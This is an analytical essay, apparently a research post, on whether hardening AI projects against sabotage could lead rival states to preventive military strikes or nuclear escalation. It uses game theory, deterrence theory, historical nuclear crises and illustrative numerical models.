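The strikes are much weaker evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop an AI project. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes them as part of a barrage against several Gulf states, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Hitting data centers as well added little to the risks Iran already faced. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, whereas a government that bombed a nuclear rival's data center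 in peacetime would risk a war it could have avoided.

### What the CNAS study recommends

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, does not include such an attack in its list of recommendations. It recommends a simulated crisis in which officials would explore when and how Washington might step in against a Chinese AGI project, and it advises preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Press coverage in 2026 nevertheless gave the impression that the think tank had called for an attack. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, treats bombing as the study's recommendation.

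TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas missiles and bombs would be the final option and would "carry the most escalation risk". The article presents sabotage as Stokes's recommendation for the United States, but the quoted words refer to "the leading state's AGI systems" and could describe either country's options.

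TechRadar also misreports Stokes as considering AGI inevitable. The study assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without assessing whether that will happen. The article's claim that Iran's strikes on AWS knocked American warfighting capabilities offline is also doubtful, because the US military did not disclose any effect on its operations.

The headlines had some basis. At an online event, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes. This is a step towards planning an attack, though not a proposal to carry one out.

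The study also cautions that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence. AGI might arrive gradually and unobserved, in which case there would be no clear moment to attack. If China had hardened its project against sabotage, the United States would have lost the option Stokes considers less likely to provoke major retaliation and be left with the one he considers most dangerous.

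### How a bombing campaign could turn nuclear

A government under heavy conventional attack might use nuclear weapons because it was losing. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become very resistant to sabotage, deterrence will depend on threats to fire missiles at data centers, with a risk of nuclear escalation. The paper calls this "a dangerously unstable situation".

Escalation could also begin without either government wanting it, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, which analysts call entanglement. The same satellites detect conventional and nuclear missile launches, some bombers can carry both kinds of weapon, and orders to both forces may travel over the same communication links. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach American bases on Guam, can carry either kind of warhead.

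An American campaign against several dozen sites in China would probably begin with strikes on radars, command posts and communications, because the aircraft would have to get past China's air defences. China might also rely on some of these to detect a nuclear attack or order a response. The United States might then attack missile launchers to protect its bases and ships, and could unknowingly destroy nuclear-armed DF-26s.

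Beijing could see this as the start of an attempt to disarm China. Chinese commanders might disperse their nuclear missiles or prepare to launch them before losing them, and Washington could mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. A conflict over AI makes such a mistake more likely, because each side would already suspect the other of wanting superintelligence for a disarming strike.

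A Chinese attack on American data centers carries a different risk, because American satellites can detect a missile launch almost at once but cannot identify the warhead. A long-range missile from China arrives in about half an hour. The United States could wait for the missiles to land before responding, because its missile submarines would survive even a large nuclear attack. It is less certain that a president would wait with dozens of missiles heading for the American mainland.

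Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centers in remote places, just as the superpowers kept missile silos away from large cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. But the silos are still in such places, on the northern Great Plains and in the deserts of Gansu and Xinjiang, and a missile aimed at a nearby data center could look like an attack on the silos.

Conventional attacks on nuclear forces do not always lead to nuclear war. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine had no way of disarming Russia, which still had its missiles and submarines. Beijing could not be as confident as Moscow was that its nuclear forces would survive an American campaign.

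The risk of such a misunderstanding grows with the size of the attack. A single strike on an isolated data center might not affect anything connected with nuclear weapons, but it would also do little to delay the project. In a larger campaign, an attacker could spare the radars and command links that it thinks serve nuclear forces, but it would then lose more aircraft and reach fewer data centers. It would also have to know which radars and links those are, and governments keep that secret.

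## When would a rival go to war rather than let the project finish?

War destroys things that both sides value, so even a state that dreads a rival's AI project should usually prefer a deal to a fight. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions both states would prefer some settlement to a risky and costly war. He found essentially two reasons rational leaders might fail to reach one. They may hide how strong or determined they are in order to get better terms, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement.

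### Why a promise may not be enough

Political scientists call this lack of trust a commitment problem, and it is their usual explanation of preventive war. A rising state can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to ignore it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when this leads to war. To avoid war, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could secure by fighting now. It cannot hand all of this over at once, so it must promise to deliver the rest later. If power shifts far enough and fast enough, the rising state is certain to want to break that promise. Its rival foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage.

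In an invented example, two states share an income of 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning everything in a war today, and the war would cost each side 100, so fighting is worth 600 to it. After a year, its rival will be so strong that the rival will never have to concede more than 10 a year. Even if the rival gave up the whole 100 in the first year, the declining state would get only 190 in total. It therefore fights, even though both sides would be better off if the rival could reliably promise it 70 a year. If the rival grew stronger in small steps, waiting another year would cost the declining state less than a war would, and the two could keep bargaining.

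Jack Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, writes that even a limited shift in the balance of power can provoke an attack if it carries the rising state across an important military threshold. His clearest example is the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Building an AI able to disarm a nuclear power would also cross such a threshold.

Game Theory 101's *Preventive War*, a teaching guide, warns against confusing preventive war with preemptive war, in which a state attacks to gain the advantage of striking first. A preemptive war may be lawful, but a preventive one usually is not. Bombing an AI project that was years from completion would be preventive.

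A bid for superintelligence could create an unusually severe commitment problem, because the change in power might be very large and take only months. The problem is less severe while rivals can still sabotage the project, because they can respond if its owner breaks an agreement during development. Hardening removes that safeguard even when the owner's motives are purely defensive. The owner would have to offer a replacement, such as the joint off-switch that some supporters of MAIM have suggested.

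### What a government would weigh

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two RAND researchers, apply this theory to AI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They identify four things that would affect a government's decision: what kind of shift in power it expects, how well the various forms of attack would work, the drawbacks of each, and whether conflict with the rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as demands too harsh to accept. A government that thinks war is inevitable has less to lose by starting one early.

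Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes RAND researchers on when an attack is most likely. Leaders would have to believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption would reduce the danger by giving a state that was behind time to catch up. Karl Mueller, another RAND researcher, assumes that AGI will take more than a few years after it arrives to spread through major economies and armed forces.

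Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and find the probability of war low in absolute terms. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this finding. They also conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from gaining one. Most writing on MAIM describes the reverse, in which the state that is behind attacks the leader.

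The difference may arise because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while one that fears a rival's project must rely on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have better weapons, and its target is less able to hit back. If the finding is right, the hardened project in most danger might belong to the state in second place. That state would have good reason to harden its project, and the leader would have good reason to act before the hardening was finished.

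All this depends on what leaders believe. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that advisers who persuade officials that AI will transform the world may help them prepare for it, but also make them more likely to attack other countries' projects if their own country is in the lead.

China's leaders might not want to attack even if they took AGI seriously. Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), suggests that they could let the Americans build it first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A government that hoped to copy the American project would lose that chance by wrecking it. Hardening would still trouble such a government, because defences against sabotage would also keep out its spies.

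### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would cause the kind of shift that leads to preventive war. He argues in his chapter of the same volume, which RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that nuclear-armed states will remain able to destroy one another's cities. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7 percent of the population of the United States, but whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. A country made enormously rich by AGI would face the same obstacle that the United States faces with North Korea.

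The country could escape it only with a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. Fearon does not see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, isolate its command systems more thoroughly or choose its plans by tossing a coin, since no amount of intelligence can predict the toss without information the attacker lacks.

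A missile shield would not be enough either, because a threatened state could deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling small devices into the enemy's cities or releasing undersea drones near its ports. Fearon notes that Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, in which size and skill decide the result, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the dispute can outbid one with a much stronger army. A nuclear power that loses the race to AGI can still resist conquest, so it has less to gain from a preventive war. If it does attack, the project's owner can also raise the risk of nuclear war.

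His argument covers only part of what rivals fear. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves and threaten global security. Nuclear weapons might deter a foreign government from invading but would not deter a superintelligence that its owner had lost control of. He also accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory its opponent did not regard as vital, and could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

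Leaders might also reject his reasoning. Mueller stresses that their beliefs about AI matter more for stability than the facts do, so a belief that a disarming strike is possible could cause a war even if it is false. Similarly, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* forecasts that preventive conflict over AGI is unlikely to the extent that policymakers share the paper's doubts about quick and decisive victories.

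There is little sign of agreement so far on how dangerous it would be for a rival to reach AGI first. Participants in the crisis exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* debated how much danger the United States would be in if China did so, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the lead would last. Sarah Kreps, in the opening paper of the RAND and Perry World House volume, sees long uncertainty of this sort as the main danger, because states that cannot tell what their rivals have achieved are more likely to misjudge them. Hardening would prolong this uncertainty by keeping spies out.

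### Sabotage as the easy choice

While sabotage still works, a rival has little need to think about war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. His simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the two countries play once. Both economies would grow most if both countries cooperated. But whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it, so both choose sabotage and end up worse off.

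Root then makes the model more realistic by adding the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might suddenly supply, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of striking first. He finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. In many such games, repeated play instead helps players sustain cooperation, because they can threaten to punish a cheat in later rounds. Prospects improve when he includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, which could give them a reason to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading. In an earlier RAND model with a similar trade-off, each state decides whether to speed up by comparing the perceived benefits of being first with the perceived risks.

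Hardening could improve the outcome of the simplest game. If neither country could sabotage the other, they could only cooperate, which both prefer to mutual sabotage. But if a first strike were also possible, a country that could no longer sabotage its rival might strike instead if it preferred that to doing nothing.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities they stand for. A rival believes that a project will lead to disaster with probability p, through either domination by its owner or loss of control. The rival's loss from the disaster, L, would be 100. An attack would avert a share d of the expected loss, p × L, but cause the rival a loss of c, so its value is d × p × L − c. Doing nothing has a value of 0.

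Sabotage averts 30 percent of the loss but itself causes a loss of 2. Its value at p = 0.3 is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 − 2 = 7. The table gives the same calculation for a limited strike and for a major attack, which would start a major war.

| Option | d | c | Value at p = 0.3 | Value at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 22 |
| Limited strike | 0.4 | 15 | −3 | 17 |
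| Major attack | 0.7 | 40 | −19 | 16 |

Both rivals choose sabotage when they can. If hardening makes sabotage impossible, the rival that puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent does nothing, because either kind of military attack would do more harm than it prevented. The rival that puts the chance at 80 percent launches a limited strike. If the developer also hardens the project against limited strikes, this rival launches a major attack.

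Suppose the project is also hardened against large conventional attack, which reduces the share of the loss that a major attack would avert from 0.7 to 0.4. The value of the attack at p = 0.8 then falls from 16 to −8, so even the frightened rival does nothing.

### How frightened a rival would have to be

An attack is better than inaction when p is greater than c ÷ (d × L). This threshold is 2 ÷ 30, or about 7 percent, for sabotage; 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5 percent, for a limited strike; and 40 ÷ 70, or about 57 percent, for a major attack. The low threshold for sabotage fits Mueller's observation that when a state would lose little by attacking, it has little reason not to try, even if the attack will probably fail.

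A rival would switch to a harsher method when p is above the extra cost divided by the extra share of the loss averted times L. A major attack costs 25 more than a limited strike and averts another 30 percent of the loss, so the rival prefers it when p is above 25 ÷ 30, or about 83 percent. It prefers a major attack to sabotage only when p is above 38 ÷ 40, or 95 percent. A limited strike is never better than sabotage that works, because it costs 13 more and could save at most 10 more.

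| Project hardened against | Rival does nothing | Sabotage | Limited strike | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | p below 7% | 7% to 95% | Never | Above 95% |
| Sabotage | Below 37.5% | Unavailable | 37.5% to 83% | Above 83% |
| Limited strikes | Below 57% | Unavailable | Unavailable | Above 57% |
| Large conventional attack | Always | Unavailable | Unavailable | Never |

Each added degree of hardening leads more rivals to do nothing. But until the project can withstand a large conventional attack, hardening also lowers how likely a rival must think disaster is before it chooses major war, from 95 percent to 83 and then to 57. These thresholds are not probabilities of war. If most governments thought the chance of disaster was 20 percent, the first degree of hardening would end the sabotage. If most thought it was 70 percent, the first degree would lead them to launch limited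 strikes, and hardening against those strikes would lead them to launch major attacks.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China's leaders would expect near-total disempowerment. That figure can't be used for p, which is the probability the leaders themselves would assign to disaster. They could consider disaster a serious possibility and still put its probability well below 57 percent.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds a similar pattern in war generally. States are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage. A large advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and shorter. When the advantage is intermediate, states have to spend heavily on deterrence, and the wars that still happen are longer and more destructive. The parallel is loose because Trager's examples, such as China's Warring States period and the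 two world wars, were not attempts to stop a single project.

Small changes in the numbers can change which attack the rival chooses. At p = 0.8, a limited strike is worth only one point more than a major attack, so raising the limited strike's cost from 15 to 17 would lead the rival to choose the major attack instead. Hardening can also change the choice without blocking sabotage completely. If it reduces the share of the loss that sabotage averts from 0.3 to just under 0.24, the same rival does better with a limited strike than with sabotage.

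### The chance of nuclear war

A cost of 40 for a major attack makes war less than half as bad for the rival as the disaster it fears. That figure is far too low if the war turns nuclear. Suppose conventional fighting costs 20 and nuclear war would cost another 100, as much as the disaster itself. An expected cost of 40 then implies that the rival sees a 20 percent chance of nuclear escalation. At p = 0.8, a major attack stops being worthwhile once that chance exceeds 36 percent. Above 50 percent, it would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain that disaster was coming.

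Burdette and Demelash state much the same condition without the arithmetic. In the passage that Clark quotes, leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expect AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction. The leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without causing a general war that might destroy them anyway.

A government could easily convince itself that the war would stay limited. Its generals might present a plan that avoided nuclear forces, and the alternative would be to accept a future it considered intolerable. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, such a government would be exaggerating what it would lose to AGI and underestimating the danger of attacking a nuclear power, and both mistakes would make war look better than it is.

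### What the example omits

The rival in the example makes a single choice. A real government could begin with sabotage and bomb the project only if that failed, or combine the two. It could also negotiate, and under Fearon's theory of war we would expect it to try that first. A developer that agreed to inspections might lower p enough to make an attack pointless, but the example does not include such concessions.

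It also assumes that hardening does not affect p, but a rival may become more worried when its spies lose access. Suppose the mildly worried rival then raises its estimate from 30 to 60 percent. A limited strike is now worth 9, so the rival attacks when it would otherwise have done nothing.

Another difficulty with d is that sabotage and bombing mostly delay a project, and the delay averts a loss only if the rival uses it to catch up, reach an agreement or make its nuclear forces safer. A three-year delay might avert very little if the same developer still ends up with the same superintelligence. An attack could even raise p by convincing the developer that it needs superintelligence to defend itself.

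Leaders may also weigh losses that aren't economic. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's explanations of war to rapid AI progress, suggests that national pride may make leaders very reluctant to give up autonomy, even for coordination they need. Such leaders could see dependence on a foreign AI power as a disaster even if it made their citizens richer.

### Attacking before the defences are finished

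The fall in the value of a major attack from 16 to −8 gives a rival a reason to attack before the developer's defences are complete. Suppose a developer has made its project safe from sabotage and limited strikes but is still building defences against large conventional attack. A rival that puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent gains 16 by attacking now. Once the defences are complete, it would lose 8 by attacking, so it would do nothing and get 0. Waiting would therefore leave it 16 worse off.

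Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call such a period a window of opportunity and list windows among the causes of preventive war. The First World War is a well-known and disputed example. Levy, following the historian Fritz Fischer, writes that German leaders wanted war in 1914 to block Russia's growing power, but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first so that Russia would take the blame. Russia was expanding its army under a programme due for completion in 1917, and Berlin expected to be worse off after that date.

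A deadline can also force a government to decide on weak evidence. Suppose that only a major attack is possible, and that the rival puts the chance of disaster at 60 percent, which makes attacking now worth 2. Within a year, the rival expects better intelligence, with a two-thirds chance of raising that estimate to 85 percent and a one-third chance of lowering it to 10 percent. If the rival can wait, it will attack only if the estimate rises, when attacking is worth 19.5. Waiting is therefore worth two-thirds of 19.5, or 13, so the rival holds back. If the defences will be complete before the intelligence arrives, waiting is worth nothing, and the rival attacks for a gain of 2. In a third of cases, it will have started a major war over a project it would soon have considered fairly harmless.

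The developer can follow the same reasoning and may strike first. Mueller notes that a state can protect its AI project by destroying the adversary's means of attack in advance, though this could itself trigger a major war. A developer a year from finishing its bunker might be tempted to do this if it saw its rival preparing missile units. The rival would know this and have another reason to attack early.

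A rival that can still use sabotage has much less reason to attack before completion. At p = 0.8, sabotage is worth 22 to the rival, more than a major attack, and it will be worth the same after the developer has finished its defences against bombs, so the rival loses nothing by waiting. The less certain rival, at p = 0.6, also does better with sabotage, which is worth 16, than with a major attack, which is worth 2. This holds only while the rival expects sabotage to remain possible. If it sees the developer blocking sabotage as well, it will probably use sabotage while it can, and will then have to decide about war before the remaining defences are complete.

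In practice, a developer would shut out saboteurs before it finished its protection against bombing, even though the reverse order would avoid this danger. Burying a large data center would take years longer than isolating a network, and a project needs protection against hackers from the beginning. A rival could therefore spend several years unable to sabotage the project while watching the developer build defences that would also make a major attack futile.

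## Would a threat of major war be believed?

A rival that cannot sabotage a hardened AI project would probably threaten war before starting one, since a successful threat would do it far less harm than fighting. But the project's owner has to believe the threat, and may doubt that any government would risk its own cities to stop a training run. American officials faced a similar problem in 1954, when they tried to deter small wars by threatening a very large one.

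### Massive retaliation

The Eisenhower administration, which took office during the Korean War, thought the United States could not afford to match communist armies wherever they attacked. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech he gave as Secretary of State, Dulles (1954) put the cost of American security at more than $50 billion a year and warned of large budget deficits. The government had therefore decided to rely mainly on a great capacity to retaliate instantly, "by means and at places of our choosing". Under this policy, which became known as massive retaliation, an enemy that attacked with infantry could no longer assume that the United States would reply with infantry.

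Dulles said such a threat had already worked in Korea, where the other side had agreed to stop fighting because it feared the war would spread. Historians still dispute this, partly because Stalin's death a few months before the armistice offers another explanation.

The threat soon became harder to interpret. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), written that March, notes that Eisenhower denied the doctrine was new, while Dulles still called it new in a more modest form. According to TIME's *STRATEGY*, Dulles told reporters he had never said the United States would retaliate instantly, and that the essential thing was to have the capacity to do so. An enemy might find this ambiguity worrying, or might conclude Washington did not expect to carry out the threat.

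William Kaufmann, a political scientist then at Princeton, made the best-known objection later that year in *The Requirements of Deterrence*. He argued that an enemy considers whether carrying out a threat would make sense, as well as whether it is possible. Destroying Soviet cities over a minor attack in Asia would be far out of proportion and would invite Soviet retaliation. An enemy would therefore be tempted to test the threat with a minor provocation. The United States would then have to start a nuclear war over it or reveal that it had been bluffing.

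China soon showed in Indochina how an enemy could stay below the threshold. Dulles had warned in his speech that open aggression there by the Chinese army would have grave consequences, possibly beyond Indochina. China sent weapons and advisers but not its army, and that May the Vietnamese communists defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu. The United States did not retaliate. The warning may have helped to prevent an invasion, but it did not prevent smaller-scale aid.

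AI projects also advance in small steps. One model is somewhat better at programming than the last, and then its developer automates a few more research tasks. MIRI's critique of MAIM calls this "salami slicing", because no single step seems large enough to justify an attack. A rival that threatened major war would therefore face Kaufmann's problem at every step. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and a finished model can gain abilities from further training or better tools. As a result, a developer could cross a rival's red line without knowing it.

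A rival's threat of major war over a hardened AI project would be even less plausible than Dulles's threat of massive retaliation. In 1954 the Soviet Union could do relatively little damage to the American mainland, whereas the United States and China can now destroy each other's cities. Kaufmann proposed preparing for limited wars so that the United States could respond in proportion, but a rival facing a hardened project has lost its most limited responses, such as sabotage.

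### A shared risk of war

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can make an extreme threat more believable by leaving part of the outcome to chance. A government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war might still do things that could lead to one. Schelling (1980) calls this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Once opposing forces are on alert and close together, a misread warning or a local commander's decision could start a war that neither government chose. The state making the threat only has to be willing to run that risk.

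The Cuban missile crisis shows how such a risk arises. American warships dropped practice depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface, without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. A rival trying to stop an AI project could create a similar danger by dispersing its mobile missiles or sending warships close to the owner's coast, and could keep them deployed until the work stopped.

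Schelling's idea suits a project that advances gradually, because a state can adjust the size of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has 50 steps. The owner gains 2 from each step, the rival loses 4, and each would lose 500 in a war. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war over a single step, because the rival would lose 500 to avoid losing 4. But if the rival creates a 0.5 percent chance of war, each side's expected loss from war is 2.5. This is less than the 4 the rival would save by stopping the step and more than the 2 the owner would gain by completing it, so the rival has reason to run the risk and the owner has reason to stop.

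The threat works here because the rival has more at stake. If the rival lost only 2 from each step, any risk large enough to stop the owner would be too large for the rival to accept. In a real dispute, both governments might think their survival was at stake, since the owner could fear that if it stopped, the rival would build superintelligence first.

Small risks also add up. If the owner ignores the danger and the rival creates a 0.5 percent chance of war at each of the 50 steps, the overall chance of war is about 22 percent. The rival must also see each step to respond to it, and hardening makes this difficult by keeping out spies. The rival might have to keep its forces on alert for months without knowing whether the project had advanced.

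### Demanding that a running project stop

States find it easy to believe that another country will defend itself. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that the United States hardly needed to tell the Russians it would fight if attacked, but went to great lengths to persuade them that it would fight for its allies. A threat to go to war over a data center in another country is even harder to believe, because nobody has attacked the country making the threat or its allies.

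A threat of major war is easier for the project's owner to make than for its rivals. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that the attacks MAIM relies on could themselves be deterred. They cite a 2018 US nuclear policy review, which they read as warning that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They also describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States hardens its AI projects and commits in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them. They consider this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

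The rival has a further difficulty if the project is already running, because it must then compel the owner to stop. A state can deter by announcing a limit and waiting, but to compel, it has to set a deadline, since otherwise the owner can keep working during negotiations. If the owner hasn't stopped by then, the rival must act or back down. The owner would have to give way in public, and may fear that this will bring further demands.

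Concessions can make it easier for a threatened state to back down. Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles from Cuba after Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The owner of an AI project might likewise want a guarantee that its rival would stop too.

Compliance would be harder to check than it was in Cuba. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. The owner would have to admit inspectors to a site that it had hardened against spies. It would also still have the chips and the model's weights and could restart the work quickly, so the rival would have to maintain its threat for years.

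### The record of nuclear threats

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. Their dataset covers just over 200 threats, made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. Nuclear states may make harder demands, so the raw difference does not mean that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. After allowing for other influences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than other states.

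They explain that compellence works best when a state could seize what it wants or could punish the target with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing anything, and using them would have severe consequences for the state that did so. A rival may have both advantages against a poorly protected AI project, because it can steal the model or ruin a training run with little harm to itself. Hardening removes these advantages and leaves the rival with the kind of threat that worked poorly in the data.

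Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and counted each state's result against each opponent separately, which gave 52 observations. States with the larger arsenal achieved their basic aims a little over half the time, and states with the smaller one about 15 percent of the time. Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war will accept a higher risk of one, so it is more likely to win the kind of contest Schelling described.

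The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig counts a state as successful if it achieves its aims in a crisis, including by deterring its opponent, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. An ultimatum to halt a running project is a demand for change, so their study is the closer match. But all of Kroenig's cases involved two nuclear powers, and most of theirs did not. Kroenig's evidence is also limited, because his 52 observations come from only 20 crises and are not independent of one another.

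In the scenario that writers on MAIM discuss most, China threatens the United States. Both studies suggest that China would be at a disadvantage, because it has a much smaller nuclear arsenal and would be making a compellent demand. Kroenig's results suggest that an American threat against a Chinese project would be more likely to succeed, while Sechser and Fuhrmann's give no reason to expect that. Past crises were mostly about territory and military deployments, and in none of them could the target gain anything as valuable as superintelligence by resisting.

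### MIRI's case for earlier red lines

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, starts by arguing that sabotage is weak. He accepts that denial is often more stable than punishment, but only if the attacker can make failure almost certain, and he doubts that saboteurs could make an AI project that likely to fail. Even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different companies, and operators who noticed an attack could cut the power before it spread. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, attacks slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

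A delay may not deter a government that expects the winner to gain permanent security and the loser to be at the winner's mercy. Abecassis concludes that the threat would probably have to include attacks on targets other than AI, which would make it a threat of punishment and increase the risk of uncontrolled escalation. He allows that a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter cautious leaders. But they might also let private companies race ahead, for fear that any interference would hand victory to their rival.

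Abecassis finds a circular argument in the original MAIM proposal too. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but the state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to AI until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis says this seems unprecedented, and he expects states to resist it as blackmail. Hardening makes the problem worse because it deprives the threatening state of both information and the means of sabotage.

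Abecassis would rather draw the red lines much earlier, around the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A rival can see a chip factory or a very large data center from space, and has years to respond before either produces a superintelligence. Such early limits would delay some of AI's benefits. A limit on facilities that do not yet exist would also turn compellence back into deterrence, although a strict limit would now require countries to close data centers that are already running.

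A threat of major war is less believable when the red line is drawn early. Few governments would expect a nuclear attack over a half-built chip factory. Milder measures such as export controls and sanctions could be enough at that stage, so early red lines would work best if states agreed on them before they needed to threaten war. A rival might also draw a red line at the hardening of an AI project, since building a bunker is hard to hide. Its aim would be to prevent defences that would later leave it with only drastic options.

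### RAND's objection and the reply

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's response to MAIM, objects that a state loses as much by giving in as by being attacked. This objection is strongest when the attack only spoils a training run, and weaker when the attack is a bombing. A state that halts its project keeps its data centers, chips and researchers and can use them for ordinary products, whereas a state that is bombed may lose many of them. A believable threat of bombing would therefore give a state an additional reason to stop.

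Mazarr doubts that the threat would be believable. In a later essay he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have an obvious threshold for attacking. His number of targets may be too high, since a few dozen sites hold most of each country's AI chips, but attacking even those would mean major war. Mazarr also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage that state to hurry.

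Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these criticisms in September 2025. They argue that threats would push even a determined state towards less risky methods, and that a threat does not need an exact red line to deter. Their example is that American generals have indicated they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how much damage would trigger this, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

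Their example is a threat to retaliate for an attack on the United States, which is the easiest kind to believe. The grid may also have survived because no foreign government had reason to cause a nationwide blackout in peacetime. The example is weak evidence on whether China could stop work inside an American laboratory by threatening war. If anything, it supports Wildeford and Delaney's point that the United States could deter attacks on its AI projects.

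The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. The RAND critics call threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to shift toward this view as governments come to understand superintelligence. That shift would make threats more believable, because a government can more easily win support for a war of self-defence. But norms would have to change before the crisis, and for now most countries regard training an AI model as legitimate business.

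Hendrycks and Khoja claim that fortifying a project and refusing to negotiate would confirm hostile intentions, a claim that is also relevant to whether a threat of major war would be believed. They say that rivals "could then justifiably consider sober next steps", but do not specify them. If the defences work against sabotage, the remaining steps are military attack or punishment.

A rival convinced that the owner was hostile would be more willing to take those steps, and the owner would have more reason to believe the rival's threats. The defences alone are weak evidence of hostility, because a developer also needs them against thieves and terrorists. Refusing inspections is better evidence. The reply still relies on the assumption that an effective threat remains after hardening, and it includes no argument that a nuclear-armed owner would believe such a threat.

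### How much belief a punishment needs

A threat can work even if its target thinks the punishment unlikely. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968, a reprint of a 1959 lecture) describes a game in which the target decides whether to resist and the threatening state decides whether to punish. Punishing would normally harm the threatening state too, so its threat is somewhat implausible from the start. The target should still comply if punishment is likely enough that the risk outweighs the gain from resisting.

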